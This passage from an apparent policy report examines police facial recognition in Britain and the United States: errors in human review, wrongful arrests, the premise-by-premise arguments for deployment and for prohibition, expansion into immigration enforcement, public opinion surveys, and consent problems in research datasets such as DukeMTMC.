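White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured this effect in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They showed people a passport photograph and the eight most similar faces that an algorithm had found in a large passport database. Participants had to pick out the right person or decide that nobody matched, and they were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points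 better. This is consistent with the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a Florida wrongful arrest case, which gives an error rate of roughly 30% for professional examiners.

In the earlier example of 50,000 passers-by, a system at threshold 55 raised about nine false alerts. If officers accepted 14% of them, as the passport officers did with wrong photographs, they would stop about one innocent person. If they accepted half, they would stop four or five. The estimate of four or five is rough, because the errors in the eight-face test included missing the right person as well as choosing a wrong one.

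A bigger database is more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the culprit. FACES, a search system that Florida police use, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU complaint. The National Physical Laboratory's street test implied about one false match per 100 million comparisons at threshold 55. At that rate, a search of 38.5 million images would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false match, even if the culprit was not in the database. A grainy picture or different software would change the odds.

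### Judging independently and in time

An alert leads the officer to expect a match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested the effect of such a hint on 376 volunteers, who rated whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers also saw an earlier decision, labelled "same" or "different". The label shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they believed the decision came from a computer or another person.

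The volunteers were still as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. This is a form of automation bias, which means relying too heavily on a machine's output. It is hard to avoid in live facial recognition because every pair the officer sees is labelled "same".

A human check can add a lot when it is independent of the software. When Phillips and colleagues combined a single examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm, the median score rose to a perfect 1.0. Those examiners had rated the faces without seeing the algorithm's scores. An officer who starts from the software's answer adds less, because the officer's judgement is no longer independent.

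A more accurate system may also make the officer less careful. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) report that, even when they could take a second look, people missed a larger share of the mismatched pairs when only a tenth of pairs were mismatches than when half were. An earlier experiment by Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010) found no such difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the Met's 2026 log, only about one alert in 170 was false, so an officer could work for months without seeing one.

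Officers also have little time to decide. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016), Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues gave people two to ten seconds to compare each pair of faces and showed them whether they were keeping up. Accuracy fell under time pressure, and people became more likely to answer "match" as the session went on. A pedestrian covers 10 to 20 metres in ten seconds, so an unsure officer must either let a possible suspect walk away or stop the person to gain time, which makes the stop part of the check.

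Fussey and Murray analysed 42 matches from the London trials of 2018 and 2019. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, 14 of whom had been misidentified. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught about half of the errors. They may have doubted some of the matches they acted on, because they could also use a stop to check a person's identity.

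The software has improved a great deal since then. The human check seems to prevent wrongful arrests from live alerts, but it is less effective at preventing stops. According to the BBC, none of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest.

### The stop near London Bridge

Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people in areas affected by violence. On 23 February 2024, he walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station, and police stopped him after the software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. The brother was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

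A false match between brothers is about as hard to spot as any an officer is likely to meet. Yet according to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted. They still detained and questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

The officers doubted the match but still did not let Thompson go, and he had to resolve their doubts himself, so their ability to compare faces was not the main problem. Thompson said the experience left him angry and distressed. He took the force to court, and in December 2024 they agreed a settlement that included a payment to him. He also challenged the revised policy the Met had adopted that September, but CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that he lost.

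### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The most serious known errors come mostly from retrospective searches, where nobody can question the person until the software has produced a name. In July 2026, the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect facial recognition results. This is the best count available, although the ACLU is a party to some of the cases and wants police to stop using the technology.

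The real number is at least 17, because the count of 15 omits two cases. The AI Incident Database lists a Nebraska man whose arrest allegedly followed a Kentucky detective's false match. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the case of "Nick", a 38-year-old father. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower figure of at least nine documented cases as of March 2026.

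Cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. People who never learn that a search led police to them may not appear in any count. The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many American arrests begin with a facial recognition search.

Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe what police overlooked in many of these cases. The table combines their account with the ACLU's complaint and press reports.

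| Person and case | What police treated as confirmation | What pointed the other way | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | An officer's comparison of the faces | An alibi, with DNA and fingerprint results still to come | 10 days |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | Photo line-up | Tattoos covering his arms | 3 days |
| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland warrants, 2021 | Detectives' comparison of the faces | Social media posts placing her in Oklahoma | 6 months |
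| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach, 2024 | Photo line-up | A home 300 miles away and number-plate records | Overnight |
| Jalil Richardson, Jacksonville, 2026 | Photo line-up | Work time sheets from North Carolina | Nearly 3 months |

In each case, police already had or could have obtained evidence that cast doubt on the match. Calling Richardson's employer would have taken very little effort compared with bringing him from North Carolina to a Florida jail. Richardson says he also lost his home and his job, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification*. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that facial recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators", according to Common Dreams.

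Three of the known cases involve Jacksonville. Dillon's case began when a man tried to persuade a child to leave a McDonald's with him. The sheriff's office ran grainy footage through facial recognition and got what Biometric Update describes as a 93% match. That figure is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The complaint alleges that the investigating officer knew of a licence-plate search suggesting that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county, but left it out of his warrant application. In October 2026, McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* concluded that police there had treated candidates from a facial recognition search as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

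Jason Killinger was arrested in Reno in 2023 after a casino's live facial recognition system flagged him as a man the casino had banned and security staff stopped him as he was leaving, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Killinger alleges in his lawsuit that the officer believed the "100 percent match" over his identity card, accused him of using a fake and refused to look at other identification in his wallet, Futurism reported. If this is true, being there to answer questions did not help Killinger, because the officer used the match to discredit the evidence against it.

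*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) describes a comparable case in Britain, in which police arrested Choudhury after a facial recognition match even though he lived 100 miles away. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor, so this is one side's account.

### Why a line-up does not confirm a match

Police often treat a witness's choice as separate evidence. A New York police spokesman disputed that his force had made any false arrests based on facial recognition matches, according to Biometric Update. Whether an arrest was "based on" a match depends partly on how much evidence the steps between the match and the arrest added.

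A photo line-up can add almost no evidence to a face-recognition match. Police put the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent who resemble the suspect. This works reasonably well if police found the suspect by other means. But face-recognition software picks out a suspect for resembling the culprit, and police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect. The suspect, even if innocent, is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do.

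If all six pictures in a line-up resemble the culprit equally, a witness who guesses has a one in six chance of picking the suspect. If an innocent suspect is clearly the best likeness, even a careful witness may pick him, and a better memory of the culprit makes that mistake more likely. According to the ACLU's complaint, this happened in more than half of the 15 cases, and in Dillon's case the witness had not seen the crime.

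An officer's own comparison of the pictures has the same weakness, because it rechecks whether two faces look alike, which the software has already established. Evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance, such as where the person was, what they own or whose fingerprints were at the scene, can contradict the match.

### Harms without an arrest

A person whom the system wrongly flags can be harmed without being arrested. Being stopped takes time and may be humiliating in front of other people. The person may also have to prove their identity, as Thompson did, which is harder without documents. Private operators can cause similar harm. The Federation of American Scientists describes how, between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted and sometimes expelled customers because of false matches, and how one such match led to the search of an 11-year-old girl.

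A third harm is a record that places someone where they never were. When the software mistook Thompson for his brother, it reported the brother at London Bridge. Such a report could cause serious trouble for someone whose bail conditions or court order bar them from an area. An officer who speaks to the passer-by can correct the record, but this rarely happens when a route is reconstructed from clothing.

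Records of a mistake can also remain after the case is over. Dillon's police photograph stayed online long after prosecutors dropped the charges, and a report on "Nick" remained after a judge ordered his case expunged, according to Payne. The case cost Nick $45,000, and a court ordered him to be separated from his daughter.

### Making the check work

Comparing the images before approaching anyone is a sensible start, since it can remove obvious errors without troubling the passer-by. The experiments suggest ways to improve this check. Forces could choose reviewers by their scores on a face-matching test, hide the similarity score from them, and have two officers judge separately. They could also insert known mismatches among the alerts, as airports do with images of fake weapons in baggage scans. That would keep wrong matches from becoming too rare and let forces measure how many each officer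 catches. Nobody has yet shown how much these steps would reduce wrongful stops in the street.

Before an arrest, corroborating evidence matters more than a reviewer's skill at comparing faces. Many forces already tell officers that a match is only a lead, but officers can formally comply without investigating much further. Jacksonville Beach's written policy called results "strictly investigative leads", yet according to the ACLU it did not specify what evidence officers needed before seeking a warrant. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely arresting the most likely match without investigating first.

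Detroit and Indiana have a more specific rule that bars police from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition result and a photo line-up. Detroit adopted it in a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested in 2020. A good rule would also require evidence that does not depend on resemblance, so an officer's own comparison of the faces, the only confirmation police had in Kimberlee Williams's case, would not be enough.

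Judges can enforce such a rule only if they know that police used the software. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief by defence lawyers and civil liberties groups, reports that a detective who had been warned that the result was only a lead did not mention the technology in his application for a search warrant. If police had to disclose their use of the software, the quality of the picture and any contrary evidence, judges could do their own check.

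Live alerts also need a rule for what happens after the stop. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues argue in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* that human judgement must remain authoritative, so that officers do not simply carry out an algorithm's output. In Thompson's case, that would have meant counting the officers' doubts in his favour. A force could require officers to release anyone they doubt is the person on the list, unless they have other grounds for suspicion. It could also state that declining to give fingerprints is not such a ground.

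## Should people be matched in public? The arguments premise by premise

A woman walking to the station may pass thousands of people without any of them learning her name or whether she is wanted by a court. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the legal scholar Alan Westin called this condition anonymity, a form of privacy in which a person finds "freedom from identification and surveillance" while in a public place. Supporters and opponents of public matching disagree about how much that freedom is worth, and about whether a camera system that checks a face and then deletes the data takes it away.

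### Why being seen differs from being known

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum rejects a common reply to privacy complaints, that nobody can expect privacy in a street because everyone there shows their face. She argues that every setting has norms about which information is appropriate there and where it may go. Her later book *Privacy in Context* (2010) describes a flow of information by the person it concerns, its sender, its recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it moves. A shopkeeper noticing the woman's face is a normal flow, but when a camera sends the same face to be compared with a police list, the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the face was visible all along.

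For Nissenbaum, breaking an established norm counts against a new practice, but the practice may still be justified if it serves the values of the setting better than the old one did. A supporter of matching can therefore accept her whole account and argue that safety is one of the things streets are for.

In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger argue that information is fairly safe when it is hard to find or interpret, even if nobody has hidden it. Comparing 50,000 passers-by with 18,000 photographs takes 900 million comparisons. At one a second, an officer would need more than 28 years without a break, while software does it in a day. The effort of comparing faces by hand used to protect everyone who walked past, even without a law. But it also protected people wanted for rape, so the argument needs a further reason for deciding whose obscurity to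 preserve.

A different objection is that matching treats people as suspects without cause. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* calls it a fundamental principle that people need not identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of a crime. This objection is about how the state treats people, so it would stand even if the police learned nothing and kept nothing. Deletion of a template is therefore a good reason for someone who cares mainly about obscurity to be reassured, but a much weaker one for someone who objects to being checked.

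### The case for deployment

The British government and some academics defend live facial recognition with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Dangerous people whom the police or courts want are at large.
2. Matching finds some of them whom ordinary policing would miss.
3. The intrusion on everyone else is brief, because the police delete unmatched templates.
4. Errors are few, and officers check each alert.
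5. The use is therefore proportionate.

Premise 1 is true, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gives examples from Croydon, where police arrested suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. But watchlists also include people who are not on the run. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. In Manchester that November, campaigners saw officers stop people over bail or licence conditions that none of them had broken, according to Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026).

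Supporters can answer that the conditions imposed on convicted sex offenders achieve little if nobody checks them, and that these offenders have a weaker claim to be left alone than ordinary passers-by. Both points are reasonable, but they support supervising people who are allowed to be where they are, which is less urgent than catching a fugitive. The case for scanning a whole street depends heavily on that urgency.

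In support of premise 2, Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) cites more than 900 arrests of wanted people in London in one year. Liberty replies in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that being useful does not make matching necessary, and that police should have to ask whether another method would have worked. The premise claims only that matching finds *some* people whom police would otherwise miss, and the arrest in Croydon of a woman at large for over 20 years is enough to support that. The number of such people is unknown, and the conclusion depends on it.

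Premise 3 rests on promises such as one in a Home Office impact assessment for its immigration trial, that all data are "immediately and permanently deleted" when there is no match. A supporter can add that, for nearly everyone, the system shows only that they are not on the list, which was almost certain beforehand, and nobody sees the result.

Opponents say that the check has already happened before anything is deleted. If an officer looked into every bag at a station entrance and immediately forgot the contents, those would still be searches. A metal detector is a closer comparison, because a bag search shows private things to another person and a template comparison does not. A better objection is that deletion can be switched off. The same camera would then record who went where, and passers-by could not tell the difference. Premise 3 describes what the police say they do now, so anyone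 relying on it for the future has to trust them.

Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, describes the technology as a successor to fingerprints and DNA. That comparison helps opponents of deployment at least as much as supporters. Police ordinarily take fingerprints from people they have arrested, whereas a street camera computes a template for everyone in view. Specific legislation also governs fingerprints and DNA, as Big Brother Watch points out, but no comparable statute covers these templates.

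The published false alert rates support premise 4, though the errors may affect some groups more than others. The rates also leave out wrongful stops that follow a correct alert. In Manchester, Right to Remain watched officers stop the wrong person and then stop someone else in a similar black puffer jacket. The software may well have matched the right face. If so, the officers lost track of the person and went by the jacket, and the alert would be logged as correct. Officers make the same mistake when they work from a radio description, so it is no reason to prefer older methods. But premise 4 should be about wrongful stops, and forces publish false alert rates instead.

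Whether premise 5 follows depends on how one weighs a small burden on many people against a large benefit to a few. Going by its 2026 log, the Met scanned about 3,100 faces per arrest. Someone who adds up burdens must decide whether an average arrest is worth 3,100 brief checks. The railway pilot does badly by this method, with over 500,000 checks and no arrests.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. This method favours supporters more, since one passer-by's complaint about one scan is tiny compared with that of a woman whose attacker stayed free. But opponents can use the same method to compare the complaint of living in a city where people may be scanned on any street. Each resident has that complaint in full, and it grows with every deployment. So the supporters' argument may succeed for a van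 parked on one high street for an afternoon but fail for fixed cameras on every corner, even with the same software and watchlist.

The High Court ruled for the Met in April 2026 without deciding whether people should be matched in public. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court considered whether the force's policy was clear and foreseeable enough, and that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

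### The case for prohibition

Big Brother Watch wants Parliament to prohibit live facial recognition explicitly or, at a minimum, to adopt the EU's approach of a general ban with narrow exceptions. The argument for a ban has four premises:

1. People may move about in public unidentified unless the police suspect them of something.
2. Scanning every face overrides that freedom.
3. Once the cameras and lists exist, the authorities will find wider uses for them.
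4. The safeguards depend on the organisations they are supposed to restrain.

Hardly anyone in Britain rejects premise 1 outright, but people interpret it differently. On a narrow reading, it means that officers may not make people identify themselves without grounds, but it has never meant that officers must not recognise them. For example, a wanted man has no complaint if a constable who knows him by sight arrests him.

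Supporters of matching attack premise 2 on the same ground, since nobody learns the name of a person who is not on the list. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the gallery. A gallery of 18,000 photographs leaves almost every passer-by unnamed, but the same cameras could name most adults in the street if they used the passport database, which holds images of 46 million people. Premise 2 is therefore exaggerated for today's watchlists but would be accurate for a national gallery.

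Katerina Hadjimatheou, in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance* (2014), adds that checking everybody can be less stigmatising than picking people out, because it marks nobody as a suspect. Airport security works this way, but travellers know about the check before they choose to fly. In Manchester, the Home Office's signs stood beside the vans, and Right to Remain estimated that the cameras could reach at least 50 metres. Someone walking at a normal pace could therefore be in view for about 35 seconds before reaching the sign.

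People who avoid the cameras may be stopped for it. The campaigners describe officers stopping a young Black man who was walking with his hood up and his face down on a cold day. The officers called this suspicious and threatened him with arrest after he swore about the weather. This is one side's account, but if officers do treat a lowered face as grounds for suspicion, the check is compulsory in practice and the claim that it makes nobody a suspect is false.

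On premise 4, Liberty's *Facial Recognition* complains that police forces are "essentially marking their own homework". Computer Weekly reported that the decision to put cameras in large railway stations came while the public consultation on new rules was still open. In November 2026 the government promised a statutory code and an independent watchdog, which in extreme cases could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. A well-staffed watchdog with access to the logs would answer much of Liberty's complaint, but it could not stop a later government from widening the permitted uses.

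A ban has that weakness too, since Parliament can repeal it, but a breach is easy to recognise. If live matching is illegal, a running system is enough to prove a violation, whereas a rule requiring "proportionate" use leaves every case open to argument.

### Wider uses

Premise 3 is a slippery-slope argument, which many readers will distrust on principle. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes several ways such slopes can be real, with street cameras as one example. A city without cameras would have to buy them before it could identify faces. Once it has bought them for another purpose, adding identification costs little, so a proposal that would have failed on cost can now pass, even if nobody planned it that way.

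British councils offer a close example of the slippery slope. The CCTV cameras they are now buying often include facial recognition and other functions, such as weapon detection, and the user chooses which to switch on. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found facial recognition enabled on 193 cameras in North Tyneside and 130 in Preston. Neither council had consulted the public. North Tyneside runs watchlists on all its cameras, adds people at the request of Northumbria Police, and has put many of the cameras in housing blocks to deal with anti-social behaviour. Preston says its only watchlist is on an indoor camera and covers people banned from the town hall. That camera is in the centre where residents go for help with benefits. Other councils own such cameras but have left facial recognition off, so buying the cameras does not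 inevitably lead to using it.

Police have also found new uses for stored photographs. Since at least 2019 they have looked for suspects among the pictures people submit to get a passport, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*. They ran more than 300 of these searches in the first nine months of 2023. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* later counted over a thousand in two years and quoted internal documents in which officials concluded that the practice "is not controversial". These searches are few beside the 252,798 searches of the Police National Database in a single year, but they are a significant change because they include people who have never been arrested in a gallery that police can search.

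The clearest recent case is immigration. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* limited live matching to one or more ports and to people who were returning in breach of a deportation order or wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. Trials at Holyhead ran from November 2025 to February 2026. By October 2026, Home Office documents described using live matching for administrative enforcement, which needs no criminal offence, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026).

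On 4 November, the day the government announced its new safeguards, journalists reported plans to put cameras in public places and transport hubs and to look for people who had overstayed their visas. *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026) noted that the relevant documents had disappeared from the government's website by the next day. *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (IBTimes UK, 2026) more cautiously described use at hubs and public events as something the Home Office was considering. A new policy appeared on 18 November. A week later, immigration officers and Greater Manchester Police set up two camera vans in Piccadilly Gardens, a busy square in central Manchester. Campaigners saw police arrests on the first day but no immigration arrests.

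Within a year, the location changed from a ferry port to a city square. It is less clear that the targets have changed in practice. The signs in Manchester still referred to people "attempting to enter the UK" in breach of a deportation order, even though the city is some 30 miles from the sea. The search for overstayers is documented as a plan.

Supporters can reply that enforcing immigration law is a legitimate aim and that a government may extend the use of a tool that works. Gikay observes that campaigners once opposed CCTV, which many people now regard as indispensable. But the first premise of the case for deployment was that dangerous people are at large, and overstaying a visa does not make someone dangerous. The government ought to argue for a new first premise before it uses the vans for immigration enforcement.

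Using face matching for immigration also introduces an error that better matching cannot fix. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in official records could lead to people being wrongly flagged. The system would identify the person correctly but rely on a record that is wrong about their right to stay.

### Does matching keep people from protesting?

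Big Brother Watch's *High Court hears the challenge to police use of live facial recognition* reports that the group's director, Silkie Carlo, argued in court that the Met's wide discretion discourages people from demonstrating. The preamble to the EU's AI Act similarly states that live identification can create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and indirectly dissuade people from assembling. The British Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, is unlikely to have eased such fears when she said she wanted "the eyes of the state" to be on people at all times. She compared her aims for AI in policing to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching.

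A state can use the technology against protesters. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police identified him from pictures posted online and arrested him in the metro a few days later, apparently with the help of its facial recognition cameras. In 2018, South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras at a protest against an arms fair in Cardiff, although nobody has suggested that the force was looking for demonstrators.

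Evidence that people stay away is thinner. In a survey of about 1,000 Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel in 2019, 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would avoid events where the police used live facial recognition, but stated intentions are a poor measure of behaviour. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) measured behaviour and found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance of the internet in 2013. But reading an article alone is unlike joining a march with friends. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, which are much more repressive than Britain, activists and others told Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2024) that they had changed what they said and whom they met because of surveillance.

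Crowd counts would probably not reveal a moderate chilling effect. If 10,000 people would have marched and 3% stay at home, the march loses 300, which is well within the usual disagreement over the size of a crowd. Those 300 would not be a random sample, because people with an insecure immigration status have the most to lose from an alert and, after Manchester, more reason to worry. The chilling effect on British protest is plausible but unmeasured. A researcher could test it by inviting people to a lawful demonstration, telling a random half that police would be using the cameras there, and counting how many from each half came.

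### Can the middle position hold?

Many people would allow matching for serious crime under strict limits and forbid it otherwise. Liberty proposes a ban by default, with exceptions for serious need that an independent body must authorise. Gikay opposes bans and moratoria, partly because they prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to write good rules. But he too would forbid matching for some offences and require independent authorisation for the more intrusive deployments. Their positions are closer than their rhetoric suggests, and they disagree mainly about which side has to prove its case.

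The government's looser version would require officers to believe that wanted people could be present in an area before using the technology there. An average Met deployment in 2026 scanned about 16,000 faces and led to five arrests, so officers could honestly believe this about almost any busy street in London.

A shorter list would make it stricter. If the list held only the 1% of people who were the most serious offenders, and they walked past as often as the others, a deployment would produce 0.05 arrests on average, or one arrest in every 20 deployments. Officers would then need a specific reason to expect someone on the list, because without one the number of faces scanned per arrest would rise from about 3,100 to 310,000. Each arrest would be more valuable but would intrude on far more people. The middle position works only if good intelligence brings the number of faces scanned per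 arrest back down.

It also faces pressure from both sides. An opponent will say that a camera looking for one murderer scans as many innocent people as a camera looking for 18,000 assorted suspects. A supporter will agree, and ask why the police should not add burglars to the list, since the van is already there and one more name makes almost no difference to passers-by. Liberty reports that Transport for London has already told a London Assembly committee that it was considering facial recognition against fare evasion as well as more serious crime.

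One can reply to the supporter that longer lists cause more false alerts, place more people under supervision and give the police a reason to deploy more often, because more deployments will produce arrests. The last effect matters most. If the main burden is the number of people checked, the law should restrict how often and where cameras run, and a limit on the list helps mainly by making routine deployments pointless. The middle position is unstable if the force that wants the arrests also decides how many deployments it needs. It could be fairly stable if an outside body capped the number, although nobody in Britain has tried this.

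### Four hard cases

If a matcher never missed a face or confused two people, premise 4 of the case for deployment would be true, at least for the software, and every objection about misidentification and unequal error would disappear. The objection to suspicionless checks would remain. The worry about wider use would grow, because the matcher could search a gallery of the whole population without missing anyone. A critic who would accept public matching on these terms objects only to the software's errors, while one who would still oppose it should be careful about relying on error rates, because those have been falling quickly.

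Suppose an officer who remembered every wanted face took the camera's place. She would stand in the high street, compare each passer-by with 18,000 photographs in her head, and stop those she recognised. Few people would call this a violation of anyone's rights, and police forces already value officers with unusual face memory. But she would be doing to each passer-by what the camera does, so comparing every face with a list cannot be wrong in itself. This is a serious problem for premise 2 of the case for prohibition.

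An opponent can reply that there is only one such officer. She gets tired, she can't be copied to 500 streets overnight, and nobody can make her start matching faces against the passport database. If the police had an officer like her on every corner, many people would start to feel differently about her too. This is the obscurity argument, and it is a good one, but it is about scale, so it supports limiting the number of cameras more directly than banning the first one.

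A complete ban is hardest to defend when a child is missing. If police have one photograph and think the child may be in a station, they can use a much lower match threshold because the list contains only one image. At a threshold of 45, the loosest setting in the earlier table from the National Physical Laboratory's street test, the false match rate was about one in 15 million comparisons. At that rate, searching a crowd of 50,000 for one child would produce a false alert about once in 300 searches. This is only a rough guide, because the test included teenagers but no young children. Even so, most people would want the cameras on, which means accepting that 50,000 innocent people would have their faces scanned.

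An opponent can accept an exception for missing people and still object that a camera network kept ready for finding children could be used for anything else. Using camera vans that an outside body releases for each search would reduce that risk but cause some delay. A missing adult may also have fled a violent partner and not want to be found, so officers would have to keep her whereabouts from the person who reported her missing.

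Finally, suppose a camera network tracks a woman in a green coat all day, from her front door to a clinic, then to a union meeting and home again, without using faces, names or a watchlist. The usual defence of matching fails here because the system has to keep data on everyone in case somebody asks about them later. The usual objection also fails if it concerns only identity checks, since nobody has tried to find out who she is.

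Her route still identifies her. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people whose phone location records they studied. A route that begins and ends at the same house is even easier to link to a person. Nissenbaum's account and the obscurity account both explain what is wrong, because somebody could see each stop but nobody could previously put the stops together.

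Liberty wants the new law to cover the recognition of clothing and belongings for this reason. Gikay would include it too, but he stresses a different danger, that police could attribute one person's movements to someone else who owns the same coat. He also sees no robust evidence yet that the tools work. A law that covered only faces would leave out the form of matching that keeps the most data about the most people.

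### What the public accepts

Surveys generally find that most people in Britain support police use, with conditions. The answers depend a good deal on the question.

| Survey | Sample | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2019 | 4,109 UK adults | The government should limit police use to specific circumstances | 55% agreed |
| Policing Insight, January 2026 | 1,001 people in England and Wales | Comfortable with police using it to search for people on watchlists | almost 80% |
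| Policing Insight, January 2026 | the same | Trust the police in their use of it | about 55% |
| Opinium, reported by GB News | 2,000 British adults | It is a step towards a surveillance state | 57% agreed |
| Opinium, reported by GB News | the same | People who have committed no crime should not worry about it | 54% agreed |

The oldest of these comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), which used YouGov's panel. If almost 80% were comfortable and about 55% trusted the police, as Policing Insight reported, then at least about a quarter of the sample was comfortable without expressing trust. The word "watchlist" may explain part of this, because it leaves people to imagine who is on the list. Someone who pictures murderers might answer differently if asked about a man complying with his bail conditions.

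The Opinium results in GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* show 57% and 54% agreement with two statements that seem to conflict, so at least 11% of respondents agreed with both. A person can consistently think that the innocent have nothing to fear today and that the country is moving in a bad direction. The sponsor, Face Int, sells biometric security.

Sponsors with other interests have also commissioned surveys. Liberty was a partner in King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, which surveyed over 2,000 adults in June 2025. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* surveyed 970 adults aged 18 to 75 online on a single day in February 2026. The government relies on a larger survey, the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, which had a nationally representative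 sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

The order of questions can matter too. The Home Office questionnaire began with questions about how much people trusted the police and other institutions, which may have led some respondents to judge facial recognition by their opinion of the police. A better survey would describe a particular deployment, including the length of the watchlist, the offences on it and the number of faces scanned per arrest, and would vary those details at random to see which ones affect people's opinions.

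### Consent and the research datasets

Even a large majority in a survey cannot consent on behalf of the people who object. The same problem arises earlier, in research into body matching, because training a re-ID network requires many pictures of people walking naturally.

DukeMTMC, the Duke University footage behind several of the results given earlier, is the best-known example. Ristani, Solera and colleagues published it with *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (2016). It contains 85 minutes of campus video from 2014 and shows more than 2,700 people, many of them students walking between classes. Other researchers could download it, and in 2019 the artist Adam Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace traced its use to surveillance companies and military research institutions. The Financial Times also reported on such datasets that year. Duke withdrew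 the footage that June. The university said the researchers had filmed outdoors instead of indoors and put the data online without protection, departing from the plan its ethics board had approved. Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised in the student newspaper.

The researchers had some grounds for their position, since they filmed people in the open, labelled them with numbers instead of names, and wanted to solve a technical problem that also has harmless uses. But anyone who knows the people in the pictures can recognise them. A student who might have accepted a campus experiment had no chance to refuse the use of their image to train commercial surveillance systems. In Nissenbaum's terms, the same images went to completely different recipients under completely different conditions.

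Duke withdrew DukeMTMC too late to give the students much control. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), found that researchers kept using it in papers after the withdrawal and that modified versions remained available elsewhere. Occluded-Duke, the benchmark for partly hidden people described earlier, is one of these versions, and researchers were still reporting results on it in 2026. Nobody can recall a file that laboratories around the world have copied, whereas a police force can delete a template from its own computer.

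Researchers have alternatives. The National Physical Laboratory's 401 volunteers were enough to evaluate a product, though far too few to train one. Images of computer-generated people require no consent, but the clothes-changing tests showed that results on them can be a poor guide to results on real people. A university could also pay several thousand people to walk around a campus for a few days, which would be expensive but feasible for a field with this many commercial customers.

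Consent of this kind would protect the people in the training pictures but do little for the people the finished system follows, who are almost never the same. As Nguyen and colleagues' object-search models showed, a developer could respect the wishes of everyone in a dataset and still produce a tool that tracks strangers.

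## Rules for public matching: courts, statutes and technical limits

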